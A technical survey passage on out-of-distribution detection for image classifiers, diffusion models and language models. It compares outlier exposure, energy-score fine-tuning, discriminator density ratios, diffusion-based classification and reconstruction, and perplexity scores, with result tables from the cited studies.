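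The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Li and colleagues argue that a detector should model a coarse description of the input that keeps only the differences that matter. They imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, a difference that doesn't help detect aeroplanes. An encoder that merges the breeds removes this problem, and Ding and colleagues rely on encoders for this kind of merging. But the same encoder would be unsuitable for detecting an unfamiliar breed of dog.

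## Training with auxiliary outlier data

An encoder should keep the features that distinguish outliers from normal inputs, but it can't learn which features these are from normal inputs alone. A direct remedy is to train the model to reject extra data, called auxiliary outliers. Researchers don't know which outliers a system will meet later, so they usually use a large and varied collection, such as photographs from the internet.

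### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues call this method outlier exposure. They tried it on their PixelCNN++, which had learned from CIFAR-10 and gave house numbers higher likelihood than photographs. Their auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned the model for two epochs with the loss

max(0, n + log p(x_out) − log p(x_in))

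where x_in is a training image, x_out is an auxiliary outlier and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the training image has the higher log-likelihood by at least one unit per pixel. If the outlier leads by one unit per pixel instead, the loss is 2n.

The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood before and after fine-tuning. In two-valued noise, every pixel value is one of two extremes.

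| Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 |

After this training, the model usually ranks house numbers as more outlying than CIFAR-10 images, even though the auxiliary images were general photographs. It is still far from a usable detector, because a threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers also rejects 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 98.8% before.

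Outlier exposure for classifiers does not need a density model. It adds a loss that is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an auxiliary outlier, and it uses the network's confidence as the outlier score. It raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Outlier exposure also fixes density models, but classifiers trained with it detect outliers better.

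### Fine-tuning the energy score

The energy score, the log-sum-exp of a classifier's logits, can also be used with or without auxiliary outliers. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* gives an example in which a classifier assigns confidence 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a house number. Their energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, are easier to tell apart.

To widen such gaps, the researchers fine-tune the classifier with two margins. For CIFAR-10, the loss penalises training images with an energy score S(x) below 23 and auxiliary outliers with a score above 5:

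max(0, 23 − S(x_in))² + max(0, S(x_out) − 5)²

The training loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times a penalty on the scores. Before this weighting, a training image that scored 11.19 would contribute 139 to the penalty, and an outlier that scored 7.11 would contribute 4.5.

The table gives averages over six sets of outliers. "Outliers accepted" is the share of outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. Both fine-tuned models used 80 Million Tiny Images.

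| Training set | Score | Outliers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score | 33.0% | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence, outlier exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence, outlier exposure | 58.1% | 0.852 |
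| CIFAR-100 | Energy score, fine-tuned | 47.6% | 0.885 |

Without fine-tuning, the benefit of the energy score depends on the threshold. On SVHN, for example, it accepted fewer house numbers than confidence did (35.6% against 48.5%), but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.910 against 0.919). The auxiliary outliers made a much larger difference than the choice of score. Fine-tuning with them raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.99 on SVHN and from 0.87 to 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Even before fine-tuning, the energy score of an ordinary classifier did much better than the density of Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model, which had an AUROC of 0.67 on both datasets.

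### The density ratio behind these methods

Fine-tuning with margins no longer aims at the density of the training data. What it does aim at is easiest to see in a plain discriminator, a network that outputs the probability d(x) that x is a training input rather than an auxiliary outlier. Suppose it sees equal numbers of both. With the usual log loss, each x contributes

−p(x|in) log d(x) − p(x|out) log(1 − d(x))

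Setting the derivative with respect to d(x) to zero gives p(x|in)/d(x) = p(x|out)/(1 − d(x)), and therefore

log [d(x)/(1 − d(x))] = log p(x|in) − log p(x|out)

An ideal discriminator trained to separate in-distribution data from auxiliary outliers learns the likelihood ratio score, with the outliers as the background distribution, without fitting either density. Training on unequal numbers of the two kinds of input only adds a constant to the log of the ratio.

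The ratio depends on the auxiliary set as much as on the training data. In the earlier example with normal inputs around 0 and outliers around 2, an ideal discriminator would give an input at −2 a 99.8% chance of being normal.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) shows that many methods have optima that depend on the same d(x). With uniform noise as the auxiliary set, p(x|out) is constant, so the ideal ranking is the same as Bishop's. A classifier with an extra class for outliers learns to give that class probability 1 − d(x). In the two-margin loss, the best energy score at x minimises a weighted sum of two squares, so it is the weighted average 23d(x) + 5(1 − d(x)). This score ranks inputs exactly as d(x) does.

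Outlier exposure for classifiers is different. Let c(x) be the highest class probability that an ideal classifier would give x if x were normal. The optimal confidence is

d(x)c(x) + (1 − d(x))/K

for K classes, the same form as in the paired mixtures of Meinke and Hein. This score mixes up unusual inputs with ambiguous ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the country of a one-euro coin, with poker chips as auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side has c(x) = 1/K. Its confidence is then 1/K whatever d(x) is, and so is that of a poker chip. A discriminator would separate the two easily, as would the product d(x)c(x), which is 1/K for the coin and close to 0 for the chip.

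To compare the methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with two auxiliary sets. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have withdrawn because it contains offensive pictures. The other was OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. The table gives the AUROC on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with the auxiliary set in brackets. The discriminator shares all but its last layer with the classifier.

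| Method | Optimal score | SVHN (Open) | CIFAR-100 (Open) | SVHN (Tiny) | CIFAR-100 (Tiny) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | c | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Discriminator | d | 0.988 | 0.683 | 0.997 | 0.948 |
| Energy score, fine-tuned | d, rescaled | 0.969 | 0.769 | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Extra class | d | 0.995 | 0.796 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| Extra class, top normal class | dc | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.996 | 0.950 |
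| Discriminator times classifier | dc | 0.987 | 0.897 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| Outlier exposure | dc + (1 − d)/K | 0.985 | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.948 |

With Tiny Images, the six methods that use auxiliary outliers perform almost equally well, as the theory predicts. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the differences are minor in general and recommend the product dc as the safest choice. But with OpenImages, the scores that depend only on d do much worse on CIFAR-100 than an ordinary classifier. Scores that also include c avoid this problem but barely improve on c alone.

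Sharing a network also helps. On CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, the shared discriminator had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.586 for one trained separately. The shared classifier was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one, and its confidence alone detected outliers better on average.

### How closely the auxiliary set must match

The results on CIFAR-100 support the main objection to auxiliary outliers, which is that they work only if they resemble the outliers a system meets later. Both CIFAR sets were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, so that collection resembles CIFAR-100 in content, size and processing. OpenImages has a different origin. If a network can tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages by how the CIFAR-10 pictures were collected and shrunk, it will treat CIFAR-100 images as normal because they share those traits. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the outliers, the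 OpenImages discriminator had an AUROC of 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they shrank the normal and auxiliary images with different interpolation methods. The discriminator reached 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and learned nothing that carried over to other outliers.

A narrow auxiliary set has a similar effect. With only SVHN's house numbers as auxiliary outliers, the discriminator separated them from CIFAR-10 perfectly but accepted 73.0% of the outliers in seven other sets, including every image of uniform noise. An ordinary classifier accepts about 66% of the same outliers. The product dc accepted 46.3%, so including the classifier again reduced the number of outliers accepted.

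Noise is an even worse substitute. A discriminator trained against uniform noise had an AUROC of 1.000 on such noise but 0.712 on SVHN, 0.473 on CIFAR-100 and 0.351 on celebrity faces. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, because a model can distinguish photographs from noise without learning much about photographs. In theory, the discriminator should rank inputs as a density model does, but PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.071 on SVHN. The rankings agree only when both models reach their optimum, and neither does on images of this kind.

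Noisy copies of the training images work poorly as auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the training images from copies with 10% of the pixels changed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.551 on SVHN. They also reran the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, which uses noisy copies too, with the original code and settings. They obtained an AUROC of 0.126 instead of the published 0.931, so the method appears more fragile than the original results suggested.

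The auxiliary outliers need not resemble the test outliers in every respect. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as auxiliary outliers, and it became better at detecting emojis. The variety of the auxiliary set seems to matter more than its size. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.785 with ten CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers and 0.851 with 30, but adding more classes barely raised it further. Concentrating on the hardest auxiliary outliers improved detection of the hardest test outliers and slightly worsened detection of noise.

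Very few auxiliary outliers can be enough when the normal data are simple. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) treated one ImageNet class at a time as normal and trained a binary classifier to separate it from random photographs of classes not in the test. With all the auxiliary photographs, the mean AUROC was 0.977. About 256 of them were enough to beat the best earlier method, which used none and scored 0.916. Because so few photographs cannot determine a density ratio over all images, the result must depend largely on how neural networks generalise.

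When training uses a single auxiliary outlier, performance can depend heavily on which one is chosen. Liznerski and colleagues used the test results to search for the best and worst choices. On ten ImageNet classes, the binary classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.263 to 0.755. The worst choices often had colours similar to those of the normal images.

Random photographs were of little use as auxiliary outliers for finding manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws. The binary classifier had an AUROC of about 0.66, and adding more photographs hardly changed it, while the best specialised method scored about 0.99. A variant that pulls the features of normal images towards a single point did slightly better than the classifier, at about 0.70. It also did better when there were only a few auxiliary outliers, probably because it learns something about normal images that does not depend on the outliers.

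### Outliers made from the training data

If suitable outliers are unavailable, one can try to generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network (a generator trained against a second network) that produced images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to only 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real images then raised it to 0.972.

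*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses altered training images instead of a collected auxiliary set. Wu, Ye and colleagues note that good auxiliary sets are scarce in fields such as medical imaging, and that collected sets often contain normal images that have to be filtered out. Such contamination need not change the ideal ranking. If a fraction ε of the auxiliary set is a random sample of normal inputs, a normal-to-auxiliary density ratio of R becomes R/(εR + 1 − ε), which still rises with R. But the new ratio can never exceed 1/ε, so normal inputs and outliers become harder to separate in practice.

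Their method fine-tunes a classifier for ten epochs on images that they rotate, blur, cut into shuffled pieces, partly cover, add noise to, or reduce to edges with a Sobel filter. They replace the two margins with the loss

−log σ((S(x_in) − S(x_alt))/β)

where x_alt is an altered image, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and β is 10. Wu and colleagues argue that the two-margin loss wrongly ignores the normalising constant Z, which changes during training, whereas Z cancels in the difference between two scores. That is true, but the new loss does not recover the density of the training data either. For two inputs a and b, one normal and one altered, the odds that a is the normal one are the density ratio at a divided by the density ratio at b. The loss is therefore smallest when S(x)/β equals log p(x|in) − log p(x|alt) plus a constant. This is a likelihood ratio again, with altered training images as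 the background.

They also prove that outliers have lower energy scores than normal images, but the proof assumes a large gap between the scores of normal images and the score of an altered image close to each outlier. They acknowledge that a trained classifier may not satisfy this assumption, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

The table gives the AUROC of the energy score for CIFAR-10 classifiers fine-tuned with each alteration. The last two rows show VOS and NPOS, earlier methods that generate outliers by perturbing the features of training images.

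| Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Added noise | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.931 |
| Blur | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.922 |
| Covered patches | 0.895 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.911 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| Rotation | 0.915 | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.977 |
| All six alterations | 0.915 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
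| VOS | 0.866 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.897 |
| NPOS | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.926 | 0.944 |

Adding noise again worsens detection, except on textures. Blurring works best on house numbers, which are smooth, so the similarity between auxiliary and test outliers matters here too. Rotation and shuffling keep a photograph's local texture but change its layout, and they improve detection on every set. Using all six alterations removes the need to guess which one suits the outliers.

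Another experiment compares altered training images with real images as auxiliary outliers. The normal data were handwritten Japanese characters and the test outliers were MNIST digits. Without auxiliary outliers, the AUROC was 0.896. Training with CIFAR-10 photographs as auxiliary outliers raised it only to 0.914, while EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, raised it to 0.998. Altered training images gave 0.986, which is much better than the poorly matched photographs and slightly worse than the closely matched EMNIST.

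Altered images can also make detection worse. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.752. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images in the features of their small network, a ResNet-18. With the larger ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.946.

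## Diffusion models as classifiers and as outlier detectors

The hybrids built on flows and energy functions had to balance classification against density during training. A text-to-image diffusion model avoids this problem because it already estimates p(x|y), the density of images that fit a description y. In March 2023, two groups turned such models into classifiers without further training: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*.

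### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. At noise level t, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. The network receives x_t and a description y, and outputs a prediction ε̂(x_t, y). The prediction error gives a lower bound on log p(x|y). Li and colleagues drop a small term from this bound and weight all noise levels equally, which leaves

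log p(x|y) ≈ C − e(y), where e(y) is the average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, y)‖²

The constant C is the same for every description. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' theorem then gives

p(y|x) = exp(−e(y)) / Σ exp(−e(k))

The predicted label is therefore the one whose description leads to the best prediction of the noise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a noise level and a noise sample at random, and add the noise to the image.
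2. For each label, predict the noise using a description such as "a photo of a Samoyed", and record the squared error.
3. Repeat this many times and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

Step 2 uses the same noisy image for every label. The error varies greatly from one noise sample to another, but the difference in error between two labels varies much less. Suppose the error for each label has a standard deviation of 10 across noise samples, while the difference between two labels averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. For the average difference to reach twice its standard error, 16 shared noise samples are enough, but separate samples would require 3,200 per label. In a test on CIFAR-100, Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples by a factor of about 100. Dropping unlikely labels early saved another factor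 of 8 to 10.

Even so, the method is slow. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on one graphics processor to identify a pet's breed, and about 1,000 seconds to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ordinary classifier needs a single pass through its network.

### Accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of diffusion classifiers and of CLIP models, which match images to text. None of the models was trained on the labelled images in these data sets. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last three from Clark and Jaini. Each group used only a few thousand ImageNet images because diffusion classifiers require so much computation.

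| Model | CIFAR-10 | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 88.5% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 85.4% | 58.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 97.3% | 94.6% | 76.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.1% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Imagen | 96.6% | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.7% | 89.9% | 75.1% |

The diffusion classifiers beat a small CLIP model but are usually much less accurate than the large ones. They are also sensitive to resolution. Stable Diffusion was trained on large images, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 15.5% when Clark and Jaini shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels.

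Diffusion classifiers have an advantage when an image contains misleading texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, Imagen identified the shape 84.4% of the time and CLIP 51.6%. Diffusion classifiers can also be better at linking properties to objects. Given an image of two coloured shapes, Imagen always scored the correct description higher than one with the colours swapped, while CLIP did little better than guessing. Imagen's accuracy fell to between 66% and 73% when the description mentioned only one of the two objects.

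For a fairer comparison with ordinary classifiers, Li and colleagues used a Diffusion Transformer trained only on ImageNet. It reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-101 and 81.2% for the best vision transformer they tested. This is a large advance on earlier generative classifiers. For example, Fetaya and colleagues' Glow model, trained for likelihood alone, reached only 56.8% on the much easier CIFAR-10.

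Accuracy fell to 74.0% when Li and colleagues restored the weights that the exact bound assigns to each noise level, so the score closer to the true log-likelihood classified less accurately. A likely reason is that the exact weights emphasise low noise levels, which mainly obscure fine detail.

### Resistance to shortcuts

A classifier can learn a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less prone to this. Once a shortcut gives the right answer on most training examples, learning other features does little to reduce an ordinary classifier's training loss. A generative classifier models p(x|y), which requires it to describe the whole input, so it keeps learning about the bird as well.

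They trained diffusion models from scratch on four image data sets and compared them with ResNets. For internet comments, they used a small language model that starts each text with a token for its class, so that the text's likelihood under each token gives p(x|y). The table gives accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. For Camelyon, the shifted data come from a new hospital. For the other data sets, the shifted data are the group of examples on which the classifier does worst, such as blond men in CelebA, where most people with blond hair are women.

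| Data set | Task | Standard classifier, ordinary | Standard classifier, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Cancer in tissue | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Land use | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
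| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

"Best alternative" is the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. The generative classifier comes first under every shift, but its lead on CelebA is tiny, and it loses almost 11 points on ordinary comments. Part of its large lead on Waterbirds comes from a pretrained image compressor. Replacing that with a simple linear compressor lowered accuracy on the worst group from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still far above the other methods.

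Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same language model architecture on the comments with three objectives. Learning p(y|x) alone gave an accuracy of 35.7% on the worst group. Adding p(x), as a hybrid does, gave 35.4%, so a density term that ignores the label did not discourage the shortcut. Learning p(x|y) gave 61.4%.

Their analysis of artificial data shows that the advantage isn't universal. They compared logistic regression with a classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class. One feature followed the label closely, a second matched the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand were noise. The Gaussian classifier put almost no weight on the second feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression kept using it as a shortcut until it had thousands. But when the researchers made the first feature four times more variable, the Gaussian classifier became less accurate than logistic regression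 on both ordinary and shifted data. The Gaussian classifier gives most weight to the features that vary least within a class, which helps only if those features reliably predict the label.

### Errors from size and background

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP to look for systematic errors. The two use the same text encoder, so differences should come mainly from how they compare text with images.

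| Test | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in natural colours: chose the right colour | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| Fruit in natural colours: chose the other fruit's colour | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| Shape of one of two objects | 55.4% | 38.2% |
| Material of one of two objects | 7.9% | 25.9% |
| Rejected a caption that was wrong about the largest object | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Rejected a caption that was wrong about a smaller object | 58.5% | 76.8% |
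| Original background | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Background with a conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| No background | 81.3% | 97.1% |

In the colour test, an image might show a strawberry and a banana, and the classifier has to prefer "a red strawberry and another object" to "a yellow strawberry and another object". Both the diffusion classifier and OpenCLIP usually fail, but the diffusion classifier fails less often. Fathi and colleagues conclude that it has less of this bias in every category and is more accurate. Their results for material contradict the second claim, because the diffusion classifier chose the right material much less often than OpenCLIP did, although it also chose the other object's material less often.

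The size and background errors both occur because the score adds up the prediction error over the whole image, so large regions count for more than small ones. If two captions differ only in a small object, the error elsewhere should cancel, but changing one word probably alters the predictions across the whole image, and small changes over a large area can outweigh a big change in a small one. Plots of the error showed that it depended on an object's size and hardly at all on the object's position in the caption.

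The background results are compatible with the success on Waterbirds because they come from different comparisons. On Waterbirds, a generative classifier beat ordinary classifiers trained on the same misleading examples. The background results compare Stable Diffusion with OpenCLIP, both trained on large collections of captioned images, and OpenCLIP depends less on the background.

### Whether any label fits

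The formula for p(y|x) depends only on the differences between the labels' errors. Suppose a photograph of a cat has an error of 100 for "cat" and 106 for "dog", while a photograph of a bus has errors of 160 and 166. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.998 for both photographs. Like any other model of p(y|x), a diffusion classifier can therefore give a label a high probability when the image fits none of the labels, even though it computes the class densities.

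Li, Kumar and Pathak make a similar point about accuracy. Replacing p(x|y) with a mixture of 0.1% p(x|y) and 99.9% of some other density that is the same for every label never changes the most likely label. The classifier therefore stays exactly as accurate, although nearly all of its samples now come from the other density. During training, their CelebA model reached 90% accuracy while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws.

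A natural remedy is to also reject inputs whose error is too high, such as the bus at 160. This amounts to Bishop's rule, because the error approximates the negative log-likelihood.

### Likelihood from a diffusion model

One can estimate a diffusion model's likelihood from the bound above, using the exact weights and many noise levels. The slower but more precise method mentioned earlier uses a differential equation, dx/dt = v(x, t), that carries an image smoothly to noise. The network's noise predictions determine the velocity v. If the image x arrives at the noise vector z, then

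log p(x) = log p_noise(z) + ∫ div v dt

The divergence, div v, measures how fast a small volume around the moving point expands. The integral therefore has the same role as the volume term of a normalizing flow.

Diffusion likelihood fails in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports that, with likelihood as the outlier score, a model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091 on SVHN, while one trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.990 on CIFAR-10. Correcting for compressed file size raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.921 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 0.080. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that the loss of a Diffusion Transformer, the type of network that classified ImageNet so well, can also fail badly as an outlier score.

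### Reconstruction and inpainting

A different approach is to damage an image, repair it with a diffusion model trained on normal images, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The repair should restore a normal image to something close to the original, but make an outlier look more like the training data.

Ordinary autoencoders rely on the same idea, but their success depends on how strongly they compress the image. With too little compression they reproduce outliers as well, and with too much they also lose normal images. In a diffusion model, the amount of added noise plays this role, and one can vary it without retraining. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, therefore use many noise levels:

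1. Add noise to the image at 100 different levels.
2. Remove the noise from each copy with the diffusion model.
3. Compare each result with the original in two ways, by squared pixel error and by a perceptual distance, which is the difference between features from AlexNet, an image classifier.
4. Express each of the 200 measurements in standard deviations from its mean on normal validation images, and average them.

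A model trained on house numbers produced recognisable reconstructions of normal images up to about level 500 or 600 out of 1,000, while its reconstructions of outliers began to change at about level 100. The table gives the AUROC for each distance alone and for both together. The likelihood and DoSE columns use Glow.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | DoSE | Pixel error | Perceptual distance | Both |
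|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.061 | 0.964 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.085 | 0.981 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.674 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | Upside-down faces | 0.579 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |

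When a diffusion model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, pixel error ranks the house numbers as more normal than the photographs, so reconstruction alone doesn't fix the problem seen with likelihood. Simple images are easy to repair, even for a model trained on something else. Perceptual distance corrects this ranking, but it relies on features from a separate classifier. Those features don't help with celebrity faces, for which pixel error works better.

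The method also did well on medical images. Graham and colleagues treated one of six types of scan, such as chest X-rays, as normal and the other five as outliers. The average AUROC was never below 0.993, although these types are easy to tell apart by eye. The 100 reconstructions need 5,050 passes through the network. Using 25 of them cuts this to 1,225 and lowers the AUROC by only about 0.006 on average. The researchers consider the method's speed acceptable for medical scans, where a warning can take minutes, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

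*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) removes part of the image instead of adding noise. The diffusion model fills the gap, a task called inpainting, and the outlier score is the distance between the original and the completed image. A model trained on images of animals and vehicles is unlikely to restore a digit missing from the middle of a house number. The size and pattern of the gap can vary, and the model needs no special training for the task.

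### The shape of the path to noise

All these detectors need a separate diffusion model for each set of normal images. Heng and colleagues wanted to use one model for every set. They found that a model trained on ImageNet or CelebA could map other kinds of images approximately to Gaussian noise, and that the path to noise differed between data sets.

They follow this path in ten steps. At each step they record the predicted noise, which determines the speed of movement, and its change since the previous step, which indicates how sharply the path curves. For each of these two quantities, they sum the values, their squares and their cubes. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the six sums for normal training images and reject inputs that have low density under it. This resembles DoSE, but a new set of normal images requires fitting only the mixture.

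The method includes the sums and cubes because squares discard the sign. A photograph and its negative follow mirror-image paths, so a score based only on the squares had an AUROC of 0.500 for telling them apart. A score using all six totals reached 0.994.

The theoretical support for this detector is limited. Heng and colleagues prove that the divergence between two distributions depends on the differences between their ideal noise predictions along the path. But their detector uses predictions from a single model, trained on neither distribution, and compares only the totals of those predictions along the path. In their example with two Gaussians, the speed of the path depends on how far each mean is from the origin, so two Gaussians with means equally far from the origin on opposite sides would have the same speed, however far apart they were.

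The table gives the AUROC from their tests, including their own runs of the earlier methods. MSMA, one of these methods, measures the predicted noise at several noise levels and uses a separate model for each set of normal images. The last column gives the number of network passes per image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | CelebA against CIFAR-10 | Passes |
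|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.990 | 0.814 | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 | 0.951 | 0.795 | 350 |
| Inpainting | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 | 0.919 | 0.989 | 10,000 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.976 | 0.910 | 10 |
| Path, ImageNet model | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.943 | 0.807 | 10 |
| Path, CelebA model | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 10 |

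The path method works reasonably well on house numbers and takes little compute. But the 0.897 that the CelebA-trained model scored on faces is misleading, because that model was trained on faces, the outliers in this test. Models trained on ImageNet, SVHN or CIFAR-10 itself scored between 0.482 and 0.502 on the same test, no better than guessing.

The reconstruction method scored 0.390 on SVHN, far below the 0.979 Graham and colleagues reported. This score is close to the 0.402 they obtained from pixel error alone, so the two groups may have used the perceptual distance differently.

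No method in the table does well when the outliers come from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects. The best AUROC is 0.615, whereas the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached about 0.87 in several of the studies described earlier. Removing the bias towards simple images does not make a diffusion model sensitive to new classes.

The 2026 noise test of Bomatter and colleagues, described earlier, starts from the opposite premise, that outliers leave detectable traces in the noise.

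### How resizing can inflate results

The path method is the diffusion-based detector mentioned earlier whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 after Heng and colleagues changed how they resized the images. The ImageNet model takes 64 × 64 pixel images, so they at first enlarged only the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the detector responded to the resulting blur. In the corrected test, they shrank the CelebA faces to 32 × 32 before enlarging both sets to 64 × 64, so that both were equally blurred.

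The AUROC also fell for other pairs, but by less. With CelebA as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it fell from 0.998 to 0.807. The average over all 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

Differences in image preparation may also explain why published results on faces vary so much. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.995 for DoSE on CelebA, while Graham and colleagues obtained 0.546 after shrinking the faces to 32 × 32. The ensemble score WAIC had an AUROC of 0.928 in the first study and 0.525 in the second. Both groups used Glow, so the type of model cannot account for the gap. The way they cropped and resized the faces is a more likely cause.

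## Language model perplexity as an outlier score

Language models are also density models. They are autoregressive, meaning they predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Bishop's rule would reject a text whose probability is too low. But texts differ in length, and almost every extra token lowers the probability.

The usual remedy is to average over the tokens. The perplexity of a text with T tokens is

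exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

A model that gave each token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. When perplexity is used as an outlier score, a high value marks a text as an outlier. Perplexity seems to measure how familiar a text is to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that, for the language model OLMo, a statement's perplexity is closely related to how often its short word sequences occur in the training text.

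### Averages and windows

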